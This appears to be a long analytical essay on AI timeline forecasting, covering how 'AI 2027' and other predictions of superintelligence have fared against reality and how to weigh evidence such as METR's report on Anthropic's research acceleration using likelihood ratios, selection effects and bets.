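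Two much bigger predictions can soon be checked. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Anthropic officially forecasts AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this forecast was unlikely to come true. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for smaller predictions along the way that people could check sooner.

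### Marking "AI 2027"

The scenario in "AI 2027" contains many such checkpoints. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared each measure's actual pace with its predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Overall, progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 (72 percent at the start) | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
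| Leading company's yearly revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how one takes the average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before combining the categories. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent. The result for time horizons likewise depends on the comparison used. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve. The two ratios differ because the published curve contained an error.

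In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected it to take somewhat longer in reality, since the supply of chips and researchers will probably grow more slowly.

In July 2026 they added a note that the figure was more like 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method. Some of that improvement is real. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion. But the August marking dropped some of the predictions about computing power and the old predictions about mid-2025 tests, including the one on programming, where progress had been very slow, so the two scores cover different sets of questions.

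The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese government is merging the country's AI projects and the leading American company is secure against criminal hackers. The team thinks neither has happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the end of September 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August had come true, about a month late. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six, a little over 80 percent of the forecast pace. The review also warned that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

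Scott Alexander, who helped write this scenario, suggested in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things go faster than in about four out of five possible futures. A world moving at three-quarters of the scenario's pace may therefore still be moving faster than most of the team expected in April 2025.

### Behind the scenario and five months ahead of it

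In November Lifland and colleagues said that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, they had said that overall progress was behind it. Both can be true, because the first assessment measures how much AI is now speeding up progress and the second measures how far AI has come since April 2025.

The two figures are hard to reconcile, though. The scenario was 19 months old in early November 2026, so at 75 percent of its pace, the world had reached the point the scenario describes for about June 2026. But in the scenario, AI doesn't speed up research by a factor of 1.7 until about April 2027. Either real AI helps researchers more than equally advanced AI does in the scenario, or 1.7 is too high.

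The measurement may be unreliable. In February, the scenario's worst result was for AI's effect on research, which had grown at 17 percent of the predicted pace. In the comments on Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had quoted the figure, Kokotajlo explained that the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. AI's help was therefore growing roughly as fast as they had expected, but from a lower level.

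Nine months later the same measure was ahead. AI had become much more useful, but the source of the number had also changed, from the team's own educated guess in February to METR's assessment of a single company in November. If the true acceleration is well below 1.7, the five-month lead shrinks or disappears.

### Two years later, then three years earlier

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI, which it also calls AGI, have shifted a long way, both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. The project has published the full list of forecasts up to January 2026 and has added to it in later updates.

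| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Publication of "AI 2027" |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and progress without big jumps |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 2030, then December 2030 | 2035 | Events running behind the scenario, and results from a new model |
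| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| November 2026 | 35–65 percent chance before 2028, across all the authors | The same | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

In the summer of 2025, Kokotajlo largely agreed with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might enable AI to do eight-hour tasks by August. Time horizons did grow faster in 2025 than before, doubling about every 135 days, but GPT-5's fell far short of eight hours.

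Some of the two years Lifland added to his forecast that July came from correcting mistakes he and his colleagues had found in their model, rather than from anything AI had failed to do.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues had raised their estimate of how fast horizons were growing. Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that full automation would come soon.

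Newspapers exaggerated how much later the earlier forecast had become. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and others had compared 2027, once the team's most likely year, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, which is still a large change.

In August the team wrote that its dates had hardly changed. The three authors' ranges for an automated coder, a milestone that comes well before superintelligence, show how unsure they were. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates:

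| Author | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, they all thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Lifland had given even the easier milestone only a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027.

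Revising forecasts in both directions is a good sign, because a forecaster whose dates always moved in the same direction could have predicted the next change and made it immediately. But a single report about one company was the largest cause of a change of two years or more, so another report could undo much of it. The error bars on the November dates should be at least as wide as that change.

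Wiblin (2026) recalls that short forecasts also spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but that by the second half of the year people's dates were later than they had been before those models came out. Greenblatt first allowed for too much progress in 2025 and then expected too little. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he had expected AI to manage programming tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy to check and checking took few resources. The true figure was about 20 times, and possibly more than 100.

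Ajeya Cotra also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 she forecast METR's main time horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the best models had reached about 40 hours, or a working week, which was well above her median but within her range, near the top.

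### Sixty years of missed dates

Forecasts of human-level AI are almost as old as the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

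These men had seen early programs prove theorems in logic and play decent draughts, and they expected the rest of intelligence to follow quickly, but it did not. Today's dispute about whether skill at mathematics and coding will carry over to other work is a version of the same question, though the machines are now far more capable.

Vernor Vinge was more careful in 1993. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his wider range runs until 2030.

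Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dated predictions in 2012 and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That is soon enough to excite people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. A three-year forecast has the advantage that the public can soon see whether its author was wrong.

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed, but this is weaker evidence against new forecasts than it looks. All such forecasts must fail until human-level AI exists, so the record would look the same a year before it arrived as it did in 1985. The record does show that confident experts can be wrong by decades, even when they work closely on AI.

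People who predicted that AI would stall have also been wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s and lost to one in 1967, though he was right that Simon's general timetable was far too optimistic. Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT and a year before GPT-4. But he had also warned that such systems would remain unreliable, and they still are in many kinds of work.

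Cautious models failed too, sometimes because of a single number. In 2020 Cotra estimated when companies could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy, and her median was about 2050. Scott Alexander's later review, which a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she and Tom Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap chips would become. But they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, when the true rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, a 30 percent rate makes training about four times as efficient, while a 200 percent rate makes it about 240 times as efficient. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from an old, easy image-recognition task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

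Some earlier forecasts were fairly accurate. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers, taken together, to have been "just right". Forecasters in an early cash-prize tournament on the site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI tests, according to an analysis by Open Philanthropy. Lifland says he also badly underestimated progress on two such tests in 2022 and brought his AGI date forward by ten years as a result.

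### Why a good record may not carry over

Forecasters can predict next year's score on a test mostly by extending the line of past scores, which are public, and they soon find out whether they were right. Superintelligence has no such test, no past scores and no quick check on the forecast. A commenter on Second Thoughts made this point about "AI 2027", describing it as two stories, one in which things carry on much as before until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Being right about the first does not make the second likely. Lifland replied to a similar remark in the newsletter that evidence for and against the leap should appear before it happens, though people will need to interpret it carefully.

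Todd's rule for company leaders has the same problem. It is based on predictions about six months ahead, which cannot show whether delays grow with the length of the forecast. If developments take up to three times as long as leaders predict, Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of Nobel-level AI by early 2027 could come true as late as the end of 2030. If they arrive up to a year late however long the forecast, it would come true by early 2028.

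The people who choose the questions also tend to care about the answer. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, and Todd has been arguing since March 2025 that AGI may come soon. Both are frank about their mistakes, but they still decided what to count. Most of the questions are about tests that a computer can score, because those are easy to settle, and AI improves fastest on that kind of work. On the broadest economic questions, Todd and most others correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on output or employment by now.

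Finally, the outcomes are not independent, because scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and company revenue all rose as a result of the faster trend that began in 2024 continuing. If that trend had faded, as many people reasonably thought it might, nearly all the forecasts that now look too cautious would have looked about right or too bold. Todd's five questions are therefore closer to one test than to five, and the result depends on when the forecasts are checked. In September 2025, when GPT-5 had disappointed and Amodei's six months had just ended, the cautious forecasters would have done much better.

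## How to weigh a forecast of superintelligence

Having accurately predicted test scores and company revenue is a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but it doesn't show that their date for superintelligence is right. To judge that, readers need to examine the forecast itself, and simple arithmetic helps more than they might expect.

### What a forecast has to include

Readers can check a forecast properly only if it includes a milestone, a probability, a date and an assumption about slowdowns. Some well-known forecasts leave out one or two of these.

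| Forecast | Milestone | Probability | Date | Slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco consensus, as Schmidt described it in March 2026 | Superintelligence | Not given | March 2028 to March 2029 | Not mentioned |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent | Before 2028 | Assumes no substantial deliberate one |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33 percent | By November 2027 | Assumes none |
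| Grace's survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50 percent | 2047 | Assumes no major disruption to science |

Differences in the milestone being forecast cause the most confusion. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely used and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Mowshowitz adds the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This point could come before most people notice anything unusual.

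The essay *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts these gaps separately. It starts from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, then estimates how long companies will take to use it that way and how long superhuman AI will take to follow. It says the first gap could exceed ten years, mainly because of regulation, although it estimates that regulation delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

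People often drop the probabilities when they repeat a forecast. In his introduction to the November debate, Patel writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year", which makes the forecast sound settled. In the debate itself, Kokotajlo gave odds only a little better than even, and those were for an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.

A forecast with a date also needs a test for whether it was wrong. Redwood Research proposed one for Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI by early 2027. It would consider the prediction clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do things like automate virtually all AI research. Staff at AI companies could judge that fairly easily, but the public might have to wait if a company did not release its strongest model.

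Some forecasters take into account that AI companies may choose to slow down. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, reasons that a fast takeoff is less likely if Anthropic is the company most focused on speeding up its own research, because Anthropic is also the most likely to slow down when the risks grow. The argument is sensible, but Lifland estimates that Anthropic's voluntary measures so far would delay superintelligence by only a few weeks.

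### How "three years" and "seven years" can be the same belief

Suppose that in December 2026 someone gives superintelligence a 15 percent chance of arriving in each of the next three years, if it has not arrived already, and a 5 percent chance in each year after that. The drop might reflect slower growth in the supply of chips.

| Year | Chance it arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of the year |
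|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15.0 percent | 15.0 percent |
| 2028 | 12.8 percent | 27.8 percent |
| 2029 | 10.8 percent | 38.6 percent |
| 2030 | 3.1 percent | 41.7 percent |
| 2031 | 2.9 percent | 44.6 percent |
| 2032 | 2.8 percent | 47.3 percent |
| 2033 | 2.6 percent | 50.0 percent |

This person would say "in the next three years" if asked when superintelligence is most likely to arrive, and "in seven years" if asked for a median. Both answers are honest, but a journalist could quote them as opposite sides of a debate. Neither answer conveys that the person also thinks there is a 61 percent chance that superintelligence won't arrive by the end of 2029.

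The median can also move a long way without the forecaster changing their mind. If superintelligence has not arrived by the start of 2030, each remaining year has only a 5 percent chance, and the median moves to the middle of 2043. Critics would call this a retreat. The forecaster could answer by pointing to year-by-year chances published in advance, but few forecasters publish any.

### How much one report should change a forecast

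The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that the forecast is right by this ratio gives the new odds after seeing the evidence.

Someone who gives the short forecast a 30 percent chance puts the odds at 3 to 7. A report that is twice as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong raises the odds to 6 to 7, or 46 percent. If the report is only 1.3 times as likely, the odds become 3.9 to 7, or 36 percent. Two people who start at 30 percent and read the same report carefully can therefore end up ten points apart if they judge that ratio differently.

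METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The hard part of weighing this finding is judging how likely it would be if superintelligence were still far away. Either extra chips for experiments or a late gain from reinforcement learning could produce a doubling, and the more plausible these explanations are, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. But it also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers can't compare those interpretations because of the redactions, so they are relying on METR's choice among them.

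Suppose the full evidence would look this alarming 60 percent of the time if the short forecast is right and 30 percent of the time if it is wrong, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that three times in ten, a summary of hidden evidence is uninformative and looks this alarming half the time whether or not the forecast is right. The two chances become 57 and 36 percent, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. A reader who gave the forecast a 30 percent chance before seeing the report would then raise it to 40 percent, instead of the 46 percent the full evidence would support. The redactions don't justify lowering the estimate below 30 percent, because a company protecting its secrets has at least as much reason to hide strong evidence as weak evidence.

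A stricter reader might ignore evidence that outsiders cannot reproduce. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which throws out some good evidence because its rules have to work for people with biases and conflicts of interest. Such strict rules also cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. A government deciding what to do about 2028 can't wait for that standard of proof, so it should give METR's judgement some weight, though less than it would give published data.

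### One report, several ratios

A report can be strong evidence for one premise of the three-year case but provide little evidence about another. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) substantially revised his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He only moderately revised his estimate of whether an intelligence explosion would follow, writing that it "still could go either way".

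For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that research will be automated by the end of 2029, a 50 percent chance that an explosion will follow if it is, and a 60 percent chance that skill will then spread to every other field. The chance of all three is 15 percent. If METR's report doubles the odds of the first step, multiplies the odds of the second by 1.3 and leaves the third unchanged, the chances become 67, 57 and 60 percent, and the chance of all three rises to 23 percent. Doubling the odds of the conclusion directly would have given 26 percent, and the gap would be wider for anyone who already thought the first step nearly certain.

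Davidson also argues that doubters can't dismiss the acceleration altogether. Something made progress faster, so if they deny that it was AI's labour, they should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought. But extra computing power could also explain the acceleration. Davidson says the doubling rules out the strongest view of compute bottlenecks, but he assumes that only labour has grown faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes.

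### Whether people move in only one direction

Tadepalli's charge that people's revisions are "suspiciously asymmetric" can be tested exactly. In the example with chances of 60 and 30 percent, a person who starts at 30 percent should expect an alarming report from METR 39 percent of the time. Their belief should rise to 46 percent if the report is alarming and fall to about 20 percent if it isn't. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two average out to the original 30 percent. Someone who wouldn't lower their belief after a calm report therefore shouldn't raise it after an alarming one.

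Forecasters have responded to news of slow progress before, though nobody knows what they would have done after a calm report. In the summer of 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast later, and Redwood Research published Greenblatt's judgement that progress was "not much faster" than before. Sarma and colleagues call such revisions healthy signs that forecasters respond to evidence. Over two years, the charge looks unfair, at least to the forecasters who publish their revisions.

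Mowshowitz complains that these forecasters should have revised their dates months before November. His criticism partly supports the new dates, though it makes the forecasters look less reasonable for taking so long to adopt them.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published sixteen days after METR's report, tested task horizons extrapolated from capability scores against figures from real work inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would push the forecast dates back by only 18 months at the recent pace of progress. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which could push them back much further.

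If this evidence is 1.5 times as likely when the short forecast is wrong as when it is right, someone who had raised their estimate to 46 percent would lower it to 36. Anyone who thinks the companies' tasks are too different from METR's to compare could reasonably lower it by less. If people didn't change their estimates at all, that would support Tadepalli.

### Five forecasters and one report

When several experts change their minds together, the weight of their agreement depends on how independently they reached it. Suppose five forecasters move towards the short forecast, and each would be twice as likely to do so if it were right than if it were wrong. If they worked independently, their moves would double the odds five times, multiplying them by 32 and raising a 30 percent belief to 93 percent. If all five moved only because of the same report, they add almost nothing to that report,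 and the belief should rise only to about 46 percent.

The November revisions were much closer to the second case, though the forecasters added something, because any of them could have found a flaw in METR's report.

Beliefs also spread through conversation. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a researcher admits that his median date is decades away after talking to certain colleagues, and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. A poll of his friends would therefore count some of the same arguments several times.

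Sceptics also rely on some of the same evidence as each other. Tadepalli's estimate that AI makes OpenAI's researchers about 1.3 times as fast and Naam's figure for OpenAI's task horizon both come from the company's report of 18 November. If OpenAI measured its agents' work badly, both arguments are weaker.

### Motive and selection

Company leaders gain money, staff and attention when people expect superintelligence soon. Critics have interests as well, since a professor who has spent years calling language models a dead end would be embarrassed to be wrong. So would a forecaster known for predicting an early arrival.

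A forecaster's motive matters because it changes how likely they are to make a claim that isn't true. Suppose a chief executive would predict superintelligence within three years 90 percent of the time if it were coming, and 60 percent of the time if it were not. The prediction is 1.5 times as likely if superintelligence is coming, so it should raise a listener's belief from 30 percent to 39 percent. If the executive would make the prediction either way, listeners should ignore it, not count it as evidence that superintelligence is far away. Likewise, they should ignore a dismissal from a critic who would dismiss any forecast. A forecaster can also have motives in both directions, as Anthropic did when it described its acceleration to the public in August and to investors in November. A motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it can't show who is right.

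Selection can create a consensus without anyone exaggerating. If 10 percent of qualified engineers expect superintelligence within three years, and they are nine times as likely as the others to join a leading AI company, half of the company's engineers will hold that belief, even if none of them has learned anything there. People who find the idea silly also rarely spend months building a detailed forecasting model, so most such models come from people who think superintelligence is fairly near.

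But insiders also see unpublished results. Their short forecasts may reflect what they have seen, or may only reflect that people who already expected superintelligence soon are more likely to join AI companies. The best way to tell is to give outsiders the same access and see what they conclude. METR had such access at Anthropic, and it took the acceleration at least as seriously as the company had in August. That is stronger evidence than another prediction from an Anthropic employee, though the test is imperfect because people who are worried about AI are more likely than others to work at METR.

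### Surveys, markets, models and scenarios

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of producing a forecast.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | Respondents know the technology | Wording changes the answers, and optimists may be likelier to work in the field |
| Prediction markets and forecasting sites | They react quickly to news and do well on short, clear questions | Long questions tie up money, and sites have to choose a narrow milestone |
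| Models based on computing power | They state their assumptions openly | A few very uncertain numbers determine the date |
| Extrapolated trends | They start from measured data | They can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau |
| Scenarios | They help people prepare for events that might not happen | They don't give the odds |

Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In a survey the year before, one quarter of experts had given it an 81 percent chance of doing so by 2040, and another quarter had given it only 30 percent.

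Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus community's forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Metaculus needs a milestone that somebody can verify, so its definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. This difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap between 2033 and the survey's 2047.

Models based on computing power often start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, and those estimates differ by factors of thousands. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by five years. The error moves it by 17 years if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, which Todd considers possible from 2029.

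In their review, Sarma and colleagues put most trust in the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the fact that forecasts have generally moved earlier, and least in specific dates. They find this shift in forecasts more convincing because independent methods agree on it, but the methods are less independent than this suggests. Survey respondents, traders and modellers all watched the same products come out, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives that can lead them to make the same mistakes.

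They advise using forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is good advice for deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. They also say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited practical importance. But three years is long enough to train inspectors or pass a law, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their warning that many preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest forecasts.

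AI may soon offer another method, since specialised AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled people on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind the specialised ones. Nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters do on the conditional questions a government most needs answered, such as how a 60-day waiting period would change the date of superintelligence.

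### What bets can show

A bet makes people state their terms and gives them a reason to be careful, but it tests a forecast only if it is about the event that was forecast. Suppose someone gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by the end of 2027, and a sceptic offers 3 to 1 that office employment won't have fallen by 5 percent. The odds match the stated probability, but the bet is about employment, so a forecaster who expects companies to take years to adopt the technology should refuse it.

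Long bets also tie up money. If savings earn 5 percent a year and the stakes earn nothing, two people need to disagree by about 41 percentage points before a seven-year bet looks worthwhile to both. For a two-year bet, about 10 points is enough. Erdil and Kokotajlo are at least 30 points apart on the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, so both could expect to profit from a bet on it. A market will hardly reflect small disagreements about the 2030s.

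A more awkward problem is that superintelligence might make the winnings worthless. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose a believer sees a 60 percent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 and thinks money will be useless afterwards. Leaving interest aside, the believer breaks even by taking $100 now and repaying $250 if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then. But a three-year bank loan of $100 at 10 percent costs only $133 to repay, so a believer who wants money early would do better to borrow from a bank, and can refuse the bet without being insincere.

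Public predictions are easier to make and avoid most of these problems. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which is sceptical of "AI 2027", puts its predictions on record because being right wouldn't count otherwise. One of them is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. The word "meaningfully" is a problem, because people could accept every figure in METR's report and still disagree about whether the figures amount to meaningful self-improvement.

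Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people who fear AI should reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far. He admitted that he couldn't define "basically" precisely, and after AI's mathematical work in 2026, one could easily argue that the condition has already failed. A stricter version would name the observation and the new probability. Someone might write down today that if METR still finds no AI-generated test designs useful at the end of 2027, they will lower their probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 40 percent to 25 percent.
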